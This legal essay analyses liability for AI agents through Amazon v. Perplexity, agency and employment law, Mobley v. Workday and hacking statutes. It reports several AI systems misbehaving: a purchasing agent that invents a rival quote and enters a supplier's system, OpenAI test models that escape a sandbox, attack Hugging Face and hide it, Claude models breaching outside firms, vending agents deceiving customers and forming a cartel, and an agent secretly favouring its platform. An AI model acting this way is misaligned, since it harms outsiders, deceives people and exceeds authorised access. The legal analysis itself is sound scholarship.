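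### Permission to enter a website

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over whether a customer can use an AI agent in an online store that doesn't allow it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead, and did not label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

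Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the preliminary injunction Amazon won on 9 March 2026. The judge relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media contacts on one page. Its users had allowed it to send messages through Facebook, but it was liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a customer's permission is not enough once the site's owner has objected.

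On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the customer, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Because the statute is mainly criminal, the court resolved doubts against liability. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

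Each company described the Assistant in the way that suited it. Amazon emphasised that the Assistant acts autonomously, and attributed its actions to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity described the Assistant as mere software with no intent beyond the user's instructions.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

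The appeals court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough, because it found that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon at all. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such traffic. That goes further than the ruling, which covers two statutes and the facts in one record. The judges left open tort claims and the possibility that, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon. They added that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, although a retailer may not want to enforce rules against people who are trying to buy things.

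The ruling is little help with the purchasing agent's entry into the supplier's pricing system, because Comet's users had Amazon accounts and asked the Assistant to shop there, but nobody at the retailer asked the purchasing agent to enter any system.

### Hidden information, discretion and divided loyalty

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that software causes the problems agency law developed to manage, even though it may not be a legal agent. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify these problems, but does not ask courts to apply agency rules directly. The main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

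The user cannot easily know beforehand whether the AI agent can do the job, or afterwards whether it made the money honestly. A human representative has a duty to disclose important facts. That duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers cannot reliably establish what it "knows" and because it can strategically withhold information.

The instruction also leaves almost everything to the AI agent's discretion. It does not specify a platform, a type of customer or an acceptable way of marketing. The agent could ask, but every question uses some of the time the user hoped to save.

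As for loyalty, Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate concern is that profit-making companies build the agents. An agent might, for example, use a customer's confidential information to train new models or produce personalised marketing. Delegation makes these problems worse. A human representative can usually appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, whereas some AI agents routinely create helpers.

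Principals normally control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt doubts that any of these works well on software. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an AI agent to value its own wealth or freedom, but that would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Human monitors cannot keep up with systems that work at great speed and scale, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Other AI agents can do some of the monitoring but may share the same faults. Even dismissal, the simplest sanction, may be expensive if a business depends on the system.

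Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because AI agents often do harm through incompetence, while the classic problem with human agents is motivation. This is less convincing than the rest of the argument. The purchasing agent was competent, and also loyal, since its lie got the retailer cheaper stock. The models in Andon Labs' vending tests also deceived suppliers to benefit the businesses they ran.

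An AI agent that is loyal to its user can still harm outsiders. Kolt argues that agents should therefore serve a wider range of interests than their user's, and that liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. Kolt also calls for identifiers and activity logs to make what AI agents do more visible.

### Controlling software as software

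Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, agree that agency law identifies the right problems, but they object to Kolt's pessimism about solutions. Penalties may not deter software, but engineers can restrict what it is able to do.

Desai and Riedl's main example is the application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A seller's API can require an identity and proof of payment before it accepts an order. A bank can refuse a purchase above the customer's credit limit, or reverse one the customer disputes. They add that developers can require software to report to its user with "little room to disobey", and can let an outsider check exactly how much authority the software has. With a human agent, the outsider largely has to trust the agent to behave well.

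This works well for the $120,000 order, because nobody has to litigate apparent authority if the retailer's payment system rejects any order above $50,000. The limit has to be in the payment system, because the purchasing agent may misread or disregard a limit that is only in its instructions, as a human buyer might.

The argument is weaker when an agent does not have to go through an API. Desai and Riedl maintain that an AI agent cannot buy even two pints of blueberries without the seller's cooperation. Comet is a counterexample, because its Assistant shopped on Amazon through the customer's own browser even though Amazon refused to cooperate. An API also cannot verify whether a buyer is telling the truth about a rival's quote. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an AI agent can negotiate and make promises before it reaches an API, and that it may hide or lie about whom it represents while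 doing so.

Riedl and Desai rely on training for such cases. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the two would add loyalty to the user and disclosure of the principal. Both would be improvements. But leading models trained to be honest still deceived Andon Labs' suppliers, so adding more goals may not change much.

### Whose AI agent is it?

Training AI agents to be loyal also depends on the companies that may profit from disloyalty. Riedl and Desai describe how such disloyalty could arise. A company that offers an AI agent can add its own instructions, often invisible to the user, to every request. Under the rules for model behaviour that OpenAI published in February 2025, models obey the platform first, then the developer who builds on it, and then the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds the item at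 $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, and the user will probably never learn that the item was available for $25 less.

A person who took a secret commission like this while shopping for someone else would have to hand it over to them. Here the AI agent has received nothing, and the company may not have promised the user anything.

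An employer can train a human buyer, and a seller can bribe one, but neither of them formed the buyer's character, and nobody can change the habits of every buyer in the country overnight. The developers whom Christina Lee calls "shadow principals" can do something close to that with AI agents. Kolt also imagines a sale in which one company's AI agents represent both the buyer and the seller. A human broker in that position would normally need the informed consent of both. The engineering controls that Desai and Riedl favour do not remove this conflict of interest, because whoever builds the controls decides whose interests they protect. Central control does have the advantage that a developer can correct a fault in every copy at once.

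One remedy would be to treat the company as the legal agent and the AI agent as its instrument. Companies can be legal agents, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal court let a claim proceed on the theory that a vendor of hiring software was the agent of the employers that used it. If a shopping platform were its customer's legal agent, the duty of loyalty would fall on a party able to pay, and the customer could claim the secret commission. The platform's terms of service would no doubt deny that it was the customer's agent, but courts consider how the parties deal with each other as well as what they call their relationship.

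The requirement of control is a more serious obstacle. A legal agent must act subject to the principal's control, and a platform whose own instructions override the customer's can argue that it was never under the customer's control. That argument gets stronger as the design gets less loyal, so the customers who most need a duty of loyalty may have one only if a statute imposes it.

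## Employment law: answering for workers and for hiring software

The retailer's contract with the supplier contains nothing useful about the purchasing agent's entry into the supplier's pricing system. If a human buyer had broken in, the supplier would probably sue the buyer's employer. The most familiar form of vicarious liability, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Some scholars want to extend it to software. Employment law has also produced a leading American case on automated decisions, *Mobley v. Workday*, though on a different legal basis.

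### Why employers pay, and for what

The usual justification for holding employers liable for harm their workers cause begins with the employer's control over how the work is done. The employer also profits from the work, so it seems fair that it should bear the losses the work predictably causes. It can usually pay, whereas a van driver who has injured a cyclist often cannot. An employer that expects to pay also has a reason to hire carefully and to train and supervise its staff. None of these reasons explains the whole rule. Control, for instance, does not explain why an employer pays for an accident that no supervision would have prevented.

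The employer pays only if the employee was acting within the scope of employment. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, that scope covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. For example, a courier who hits a cyclist while delivering parcels is within scope, but one who borrows the van for a weekend at the beach is not.

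Some courts ask instead whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the business. In a 1968 case, a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of the dry dock holding it and damaged the dock. He was not trying to serve the government, but a federal appeals court made the government pay because sailors returning from shore leave are a foreseeable danger to the docks they walk through.

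An employee who breaks the employer's rules is normally still acting within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers a card forbidding them to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival and overturned it. The company was liable because the driver was doing its business, however badly. Courts treat a personal grudge differently. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had posted his colleagues' payroll data online to get back at the company.

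Businesses are usually not vicariously liable for what independent contractors do. A shop that hires a plumbing firm, for example, specifies the result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. To tell contractors from employees, courts look at who controls the details of the work, who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts and whether the work is part of the regular business. A business still answers for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor, for certain duties that it cannot delegate and for some unusually dangerous work.

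A human buyer who gave the false quote in the purchasing agent's place would probably have been acting within the scope of employment, because the retailer assigned the bargaining and asked for lower costs, and the quote lowered them. A rule against lying would not have protected the retailer from liability, just as the card did not protect the bus company. The break-in is less clear. The retailer would say that no buyer's job includes entering other people's computers, and the supplier would reply that the buyer did it to get cheaper stock for the retailer. The supplier has the better argument under the Restatement's test.

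That test would probably catch most misconduct by AI agents, which are never off duty and tend to go wrong while pursuing the goal they were given. It works less well for an AI agent that has picked up some other goal in training. The characteristic-risk test works better in that case because it does not depend on what the worker was trying to do.

Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends on the right to control the work. Hospitals employ surgeons, for example, without telling them where to cut. The retailer can change the purchasing agent's instructions, restrict its access or stop it at any moment. The retailer might also argue that the agent resembles a contractor because the choice of means was left to the software, but this control makes the argument weak.

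### The missing wrongdoer

An employer is vicariously liable only if the worker did something wrong. If a courier drives carefully and a pedestrian steps out in front of the van, the courier has committed no tort, so the employer is not vicariously liable. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot breach one. The retailer can therefore admit everything the purchasing agent did and still deny that the agent committed a wrong for which the retailer could be vicariously liable.

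A court or legislature could close the gap by pretending that the machine can do wrong. Roman law offers a partial precedent. *Operational Agency* recounts that slaves were not legal persons, yet their masters answered for their business dealings. A master was liable in full for a transaction he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed. A similar cap would appeal to a retailer that gives its purchasing agent $50,000 to spend, but it would leave the supplier $150,000 short. For thefts and other wrongs, a Roman master could pay the damages or hand over the slave. But Roman law accepted that a slave could do wrong, which modern law has not accepted about software.

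The legal scholar Anat Lior proposed a modern version in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). Lior compares AI systems to products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", and argues that a legal agent is the best analogy. The human or company behind the system would then be strictly liable for the accidents it causes, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. This puts liability on someone who can pay, and the AI system does not have to become a legal person. But an employer's strict liability means only that its own carefulness is no defence. Someone still has to decide whether the worker behaved wrongly, and the analogy does not supply a standard for judging a machine.

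Mihailis Diamantis proposes a more specific test for liability in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The company should then be liable for any harm the algorithm causes, as though a human employee had done the same thing. Diamantis worries that companies otherwise have a reason to automate jobs just because they pay less for harm done by software.

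This proposal is less demanding than ordinary strict liability, because the retailer would pay for a loss its purchasing agent caused only if a human buyer who behaved the same way would have committed a tort. It would owe nothing for driving a hard bargain. The comparison gets harder when no human does the job in a similar way. A court can say how a careful buyer negotiates, but it has no careful employee to compare with a system that conducts 10,000 negotiations at once. The false quote raises a further problem, because the tort of deceit requires a particular state of mind.

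*Operational Agency* tries to avoid the pretence by having courts examine an AI system's safety features as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This fits existing law more easily, but it makes the case about human carelessness again. A careful retailer would owe nothing, which is the result vicarious liability exists to prevent.

### Who is the employer?

More than one company can meet Diamantis's test. The retailer instructs the purchasing agent, sets its permissions and gets the cheap stock. The developer trained the model, may be able to change it overnight and collects a fee.

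Courts have faced a similar problem with workers whom one business hires out to another. In a case that reached Britain's House of Lords in 1946, a harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured a man. Although the contract described the driver as the stevedores' servant, the harbour board had to pay, because the stevedores could tell him which cargo to move but not how to work the crane. On that reasoning, the developer looks like the purchasing agent's employer, because the retailer told the agent what to buy but the developer's training shaped how it bargained. For the break-in, the retailer looks more like the employer if it could have prevented the incident by restricting the agent's access.

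A court can hold two companies vicariously liable for the same worker's act. The English Court of Appeal did so in 2005, after a fitter's mate flooded a factory, and divided the damages equally between the companies. Joint liability would help the supplier, which could collect from whichever company had the money.

Dismissal and discipline also work less well for AI agents than for employees. Kolt's doubt that incentives work on software matters less here, since vicarious liability is meant to influence the employer, but a deployer can do only so much in response. The retailer can narrow the purchasing agent's permissions, require approval for large orders or cancel its subscription. It usually cannot retrain the underlying model, and a replacement from the same developer may behave the same way. Dismissing a dishonest human buyer removes the problem, but when a company stops using an AI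 agent, copies of the same model go on bargaining for other customers. Making only the deployer pay would therefore put little direct pressure on the developer, which is best placed to fix the fault.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells human-resources software, including tools that help employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another job he didn't get asked for much the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for the same employer.

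Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his theories of why the law covered Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. After he amended it, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

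Workday replied that it was a software vendor, and that the statutes apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and discard everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor would not be its agent, because the employer would be making the choice itself. Workday's tools allegedly play a part in the hiring decision by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

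Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin observed that if the vendor was not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be.

The legal agent in this ruling's holding is Workday, the company, which allegedly used its software to do the employers' screening. Commentators sometimes mistake the software for the agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, for example, writes that, on the court's reasoning, Workday's AI tools "could function as the employer's agent". The mistake is easy to make because one passage of Lin's ruling compares delegating work to "an automated agent" with delegating it to a live human.

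This is why the case avoids the problem of the missing wrongdoer. Workday is a legal person with duties of its own, and Mobley is suing it for its own conduct. The surviving federal claims also allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. The purchasing agent's supplier cannot bring a similar claim, because no comparable statute makes a developer liable for its software's effects on a supplier's profits.

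Under the common law of agency, a customer's lack of control helps the vendor. Lin instead treated the lack of tight control by Workday's customers as a reason to hold Workday liable, since suing the customers alone might not correct its behaviour. She also read civil rights statutes broadly, whereas the appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* read an anti-hacking statute narrowly.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt into. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The AI must also have rejected them automatically or passed its result to the employer. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, grades the fit between an applicant's skills and a job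 from "strong" to "low". Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin held that the size of the group was not a reason to deny certification, and found that the applicants had enough in common because they were all challenging the same recommendation system. The standard at this stage was low, close to a test of whether the allegations were plausible.

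Workday then argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere agree. Lin ruled against Workday in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026), but a higher court could still side with the company.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday says recruiters make the decisions and there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the great majority of those who joined, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and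 silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a challenged feature as from 112 that had.

That last comparison is awkward for the plaintiffs, but most employers reject or never answer most applicants. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications succeed, with the features on and off. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the employers' data did not include it. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

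Workday's scoring tools are much simpler than an AI agent that finds, interviews and rejects candidates. Lin's reasoning would apply more easily to the agent, because its vendor would be doing more of the employer's job. The agent's autonomy would therefore increase the vendor's exposure to liability.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California law also applies to vendors. In *Raines v US Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), job applicants sued a company that carried out medical screening for employers. The California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for discrimination. Lin relied on that decision in June 2026 when she allowed state claims against Workday to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026) that Workday's liability under state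 law does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the same approach to automated decisions. They prohibit employers from using automated systems that discriminate against applicants or employees on a protected ground. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* notes that they cover employers with five or more employees, at least one of them in California. The regulations define an agent as a person who performs an employer's traditional functions, including through an automated system, so a software vendor can be an agent but the software itself cannot.

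California's AI employment regulations make the presence or absence of anti-bias testing relevant evidence when someone brings a claim. An employer that skips testing does not break the rules by that alone, but it will have less to show a court. Law firms differ in how they describe this. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, lists testing among the requirements, a stricter description than the regulations support.

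Employers must also keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). These records should help future applicants find out whether software scored them, but may not help them prove age discrimination, because an employer could keep every score without recording anyone's age.

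## Hacking and other offences that require intent

A human buyer who entered the supplier's pricing system without permission could be prosecuted, whatever the employer owed in damages. Hacking is a crime in most countries, but like most serious crimes it requires a mental element, such as intent, and nobody at the retailer or the developer meant the purchasing agent to enter the system. The same problem arises in a much larger real case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026.

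### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. According to Fortune (2026), it ran them without the guardrails that might normally limit cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with one restricted link to the outside. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models escaped on 9 July. Two days later they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July, counted about 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not identify its own models as the intruders until some days later. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the models were loose on the internet for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

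Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers. 葉 (2026) reported in a Taiwanese news article, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, that the agents also tried to hide what they had done.

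Criminal law distinguishes motive from intention, so someone with a fairly harmless motive, such as curiosity about scoring, can still intend the act. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the marking scheme only wants to know about marks, but still intends to be in the office. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly says that "rogue" agents may have no malicious intent and simply pursue an assigned goal by methods that exceed their authorised scope. The main American hacking offence does not require malice.

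OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed, and it disclosed a fourth incident by early September. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

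### An act that may be nobody's crime

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI attack and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the same comparison for civil liability. He writes that if a human employee had broken in, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct (quoted in eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

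Ohm's exercise gives a less clear answer for Anthropic. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was "aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. An employee whose manager had said the target was a simulation would have a real defence, but each sign to the contrary that the employee ignored would weaken it. So even if a rule treated AI agents exactly like employees, courts would still have to decide what an AI agent knew.

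The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* held that only a person can do this, so the AI agents can't commit the offence, but OpenAI could, because a company is a legal person. OpenAI also lacks Perplexity's best argument, that its customers were the ones accessing Amazon, because no customer was involved in accessing Hugging Face.

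The word "intentionally" is a greater obstacle to liability. Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in 1986 so that people who accessed someone else's files by accident would not be criminals. OpenAI did not mean to enter Hugging Face's computers and did not tell anyone to do so.

American courts convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's intent to the company. The Supreme Court approved this in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates. But *Operational Agency* points out that this method still requires a human with guilty intent. In 1987 a federal appeals court went further and let a jury combine what different employees of a bank had known. That would not help here, because no employee knew about the attack.

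OpenAI would not be an accomplice either. According to Just Security, secondary liability covers those who assist, encourage or conspire with others to commit a crime, and on this view nobody committed one. This difficulty does not arise when a human intends the crime. Someone who orders an AI agent to steal a company's files is as guilty as someone who sends a small child to steal a bicycle.

The supplier in the purchasing-agent case would have to prove intentional access in a civil suit, just as a prosecutor would in a criminal case, because the CFAA lets victims sue only over a violation. The Act also expressly excludes civil claims for negligent software design, which blocks the obvious claim against the developer. Even if the supplier won, it might not recover the $200,000 it lost by selling stock too cheaply, because "loss" under the Act mainly means the cost of investigating an intrusion,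 repairing the damage and coping with interrupted service.

The false quote raises a similar difficulty, because deceit requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

If one of the retailer's managers reads the logs, sees that the purchasing agent entered the pricing system and lets the agent carry on, the next entry looks much more intentional. This gives managers a reason not to read the logs. Courts can partly deal with that through wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but this doesn't cover a manager who never suspected anything.

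### Looking for a reckless human

One answer is to look for somebody who took an unacceptable risk, rather than somebody who wanted the break-in. Gervais and Nay prefer this for criminal cases. They reject attributing criminal intent to an AI agent, because punishment presupposes something that people can meaningfully blame and sanction. They instead use recklessness, which the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

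Published experiments make it harder for a company to say it was unaware of the risk. When Gervais and Nay sabotaged an AI agent's attempts to build a web server, it finished the job most often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once. This should worry anyone who relies on a barrier to contain an AI agent, because large obstacles made the agent abandon its approach and invent another, while small ones led it to patch the approach it already had.

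Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could argue that a company in OpenAI's position was reckless, because it set highly capable models to exploit software weaknesses, deliberately disabled safeguards and left a restricted route to the internet. They point to a CFAA clause that punishes anyone who "recklessly causes damage".

This clause covers reckless damage, but only by someone who accessed the computer intentionally. Unlike OpenAI, the defendants in the two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite meant to reach the computers they harmed. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that crippled computers across the early internet. He had written it to get into other people's machines, but misjudged how fast it would spread. In a 2021 case, Porsche had sent customers' cars a software update that caused unintended damage.

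Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in privacy and AI, is more optimistic. Kajunju thinks the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they might, but no company could say so after a second, third or fourth incident.

Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness but does not establish intent. A company that builds skyscrapers for decades knows that some of its workers will probably be hurt, but courts do not find that it injures them intentionally. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more investigations, but it cannot remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

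A new offence could cover hacking that nobody intended. The British hacking statute dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, asks whether Britain should criminalise the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause real cyber harm. Gervais and Nay suggest similar "endangerment offences", which, like laws against reckless driving, punish people for creating certain risks even when no harm follows. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the company knew about its containment, but not that anyone meant to target Hugging Face. Developers still need to test how well their models can hack, so legislators would have to decide how much containment such tests require. Gervais and Nay accept that a badly drawn offence could discourage useful work, and regard criminal law as a backstop.

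Victims can already sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof that the defendant knew of the risk. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that if such breaches become more frequent, it may become easier to argue that they were foreseeable. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a guardrail, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. This is sensible, but a record that can show the company thought the risk was justified also proves that the company knew about it.

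### Judging the conduct by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions. They fear that companies could escape liability by replacing people, who can have guilty minds, with software that cannot. They propose an objective standard, either presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions or testing whether people behaved reasonably.

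Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. In the United States, a politician who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that makes up a bribery conviction does not know anything in this sense, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company behind it had taken reasonable precautions against such false statements.

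In a civil case, the presumption would solve the supplier's problem fairly well. A supplier who hears that a rival has quoted less will foreseeably cut its price, so a court would presume that the purchasing agent made the statement to get a lower price. Ayres and Balkin would hold the humans and companies using the program responsible for that presumed intention.

A company on trial for hacking in the United States would have grounds to challenge the presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The instruction could have relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove intent. The reasonableness standard avoids this problem because it does not depend on intent, but for the same reason it cannot establish the intent that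 some offences require.

### Inferring intent and attributing it to a company

Gervais and Nay reject machine intent in criminal law but are more willing to use it in civil cases. They argue that courts infer intentions from behaviour and never observe them directly. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court made him sell because the buyer could reasonably take him to be serious.

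They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's behaviour as intentional:

- whether it chose its own strategy;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky or sensitive the setting is.

If the factors point towards intent, the court attributes the conduct to a company. The purchasing agent chose the false quote by itself and used it to pursue the goal of lowering costs. A court could treat this as a deliberate lie by the retailer, which would give the supplier a fraud claim and let it avoid the economic loss rule.

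The last two factors are odd ones to include. If nobody can explain why a system did something, that is a reason to make the company disprove intent, since the company controls the system and the supplier cannot examine it, but it is hardly evidence that the system acted on purpose. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their factors justify attribution and do not establish intent as a fact about the machine, and a court that used them should acknowledge this too.

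Ward and colleagues have a more exact test, according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). They define an outcome as intentional if it is the reason the agent chose one course of action over another. The test asks whether the agent would still have acted as it did if the outcome was going to happen anyway. For the false quote, the outcome is the supplier's belief that a rival is cheaper. If the purchasing agent would not have invented the quote had the supplier already believed this, then it invented the quote to create that belief.

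This can only be a thought experiment with a human buyer. If the buyer is an AI agent, an investigator could restore the conversation to the moment before the lie, change what the supplier believes and run it again many times. If the agent invented a quote in 400 of 1,000 runs when the supplier had heard of no rival offer, but in 10 of 1,000 when the supplier already believed there was one, that would be better evidence than most fraud trials have. But the investigator needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced or may refuse to share. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not given outside investigators access to the internal model largely responsible for starting the Hugging Face attack.

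A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a simpler and harsher rule. Anyone who deploys an AI model would be liable for its actions as if they had done the same thing themselves, and where liability depends on intent, the test would be whether the AI had that intent. Under this rule, OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face. The rule is attractive for deciding who pays, but if it also decided who is a criminal, a company with excellent safeguards would be convicted alongside one that had none.

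### What reasoning traces can prove

Many models write text, known as a reasoning trace, while working on a problem, and this looks like direct evidence of intent. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, had 20 commercially available models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The researchers neither told the AI agents to break rules nor forbade it. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that some agents refused refunds by passing off defects as normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Three formed a price-fixing cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. One member later caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war", and the cartel broke up.

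Soltes regards the misconduct as deliberate and says the reasoning logs can sometimes be read as resembling *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind. Some of the logs do look incriminating, but the refund logs are less clear. The simulation charged the agents for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money, and some went from weighing each refund request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. Customers were no better off for this, but an agent that has stopped considering refunds leaves much less evidence of intent than one that plots against each customer.

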